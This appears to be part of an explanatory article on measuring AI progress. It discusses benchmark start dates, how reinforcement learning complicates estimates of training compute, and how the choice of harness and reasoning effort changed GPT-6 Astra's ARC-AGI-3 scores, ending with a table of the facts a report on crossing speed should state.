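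According to *Our latest work*, in the month to 3 December Epoch AI published estimates of Anthropic's spending on computing (nearly $10 billion in the third quarter) and Google's chip supply. It also published tests of newer versions of Astra and of Anthropic's Claude Fable on its own staff's work, but no estimate of the training compute of any closed model from 2026. Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute much more easily than the share that went into one model, because data centres and financial accounts are hard to hide.

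### Why the clock starts when a test is released

Release dates and test scores are public, so calendar time has become the default measure for models whose developers do not publish their compute. The most striking intervals come from two tests.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025. The best score at release was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later, which means it missed one problem.

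The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first had 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the early models' correct answers may have been marked wrong, so the starting score could have been higher than 5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 87.8% on the corrected set, so most of the increase came before Astra.

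ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The best score was about 0.5% when the foundation released the games in March 2026. Less than six months later, in September, Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

These intervals are much shorter than the 49 years of computer chess partly because they start late. Chess had rated players for decades before programs improved, so AI Impacts could look for the first program at a beginner's level. A new test has no earlier scores, and its designers usually choose tasks that existing systems fail. The measured interval therefore starts on the day of release, with scores near zero, even though people had worked on mathematics programs since the 1950s and on programs that learn video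 games for more than a decade.

Researchers could measure progress from an earlier date by running older models on the new test, much as the testers behind the Swedish chess list played old machines against new ones. This doesn't help much when the test has no easy questions. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and a far weaker model would get almost the same score.

Neither starting score corresponds to a human beginner, and the top of the human range is also unclear because FrontierMath has no standard human score for the full tier. The mathematicians who wrote the problems know the answers, but a single mathematician would probably solve only those close to their own field. As a result, nobody can say when AI passed the best individual.

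ARC-AGI-3 has a better human reference. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions that successful players took. Players who need more actions score lower, so a person can solve every game and still score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September, so AI probably passed the average tester between those dates. The comparison is loose because the 48% appears to come from the public games, while the models' scores come from a semi-private set. The score of the best human player is unknown.

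### Why more training compute doesn't always mean a stronger model

Even if every developer published its training compute, outsiders could no longer use it to rank models by strength. GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding, but probably used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the training that follows a model's main run on text (pre-training).

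Until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Developers then found ways to use far more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this let them cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. For example, a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale because that would have taken more time, experiments and data than it had.

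The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning then grew quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI reported using ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI expected the gains that needed little compute to run out and the next flagship to need more compute than GPT-4.5, which fits OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run.

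The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that people didn't judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the largest runs were growing fivefold a year.

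Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to estimate. For its study of research spending, Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training but 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. An outsider who knows the total chip-hours but not how the developer divided them between the two could therefore misestimate compute by a factor of two or more.

People also disagree about what belongs in the total. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's total may or may not include the compute used to train the larger one. OpenAI used other models to help supervise Astra's training, and Brockman said that much of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, work that may do little to raise its test scores.

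### One model, six settings and two harnesses

The compute a model uses while answering also affects its score, as Jones found with search in Hex. OpenAI lets users choose how much Astra reasons before it acts. ARC Prize tested Astra at all six settings on the semi-private games, with two harnesses (the software that shows the model each game and passes its moves back).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
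|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally raised the score, though Astra did worse at low effort than with none. Total cost fell at the higher settings, probably because a model that understands a game sooner makes fewer moves. More compute per move can therefore reduce compute per game, so a report should state which of the two it gives.

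The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter harness and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The Standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it used compaction, which summarises a conversation when the text outgrows the model's memory.

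OpenAI had found the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports of Astra's release, including TNW's own, compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. The other 37 of the 92 points, about 40% of the apparent progress, came from changing the harness.

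ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it treats them alike. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The choice of harness matters less for dating when AI passed the average tester, since Sol was below 48% with either harness and Astra was above it with both.

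### What a report on crossing speed should state

Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked researchers to report their compute consistently, so that others could tell how much progress comes from larger runs and how much from better methods. Supporting a claim about how fast AI crossed a range of skill requires a few more facts, which the table lists for AlphaZero's chess run and for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

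| What to state | AlphaZero, chess | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints: the two levels of skill, and who or what sets them | Random play to passing Stockfish; it matched the best human at about step 110,000, by Bratko's estimate | 0.5% (the best model at the test's release) to 62.7%; average human tester about 48%; best human unknown |
| Dates | Preprint in December 2017; dates of the run not published | March to September 2026; dates of the run not published |
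| Chips and hours | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, for 4 hours | More than 100,000 GPUs; hours not published |
| Experience | About 19 million games, or 6,500 years at an hour a game and eight hours a day | Not published |
| Compute per answer, and the test setup | One second a move, about 80,000 positions | $26,098 for the whole test with the Standard harness at maximum effort; FLOP not published |
| Development cost | Not published; at least seven times the run's chip-hours if AlphaGo Zero's three-day run counts | Not published |

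The most useful figure OpenAI could add to Astra's column is the length of the run, which would let outsiders calculate its chip-hours. To estimate the FLOP, they would still have to guess the chips' utilisation, which depends on how much of the run was reinforcement learning.
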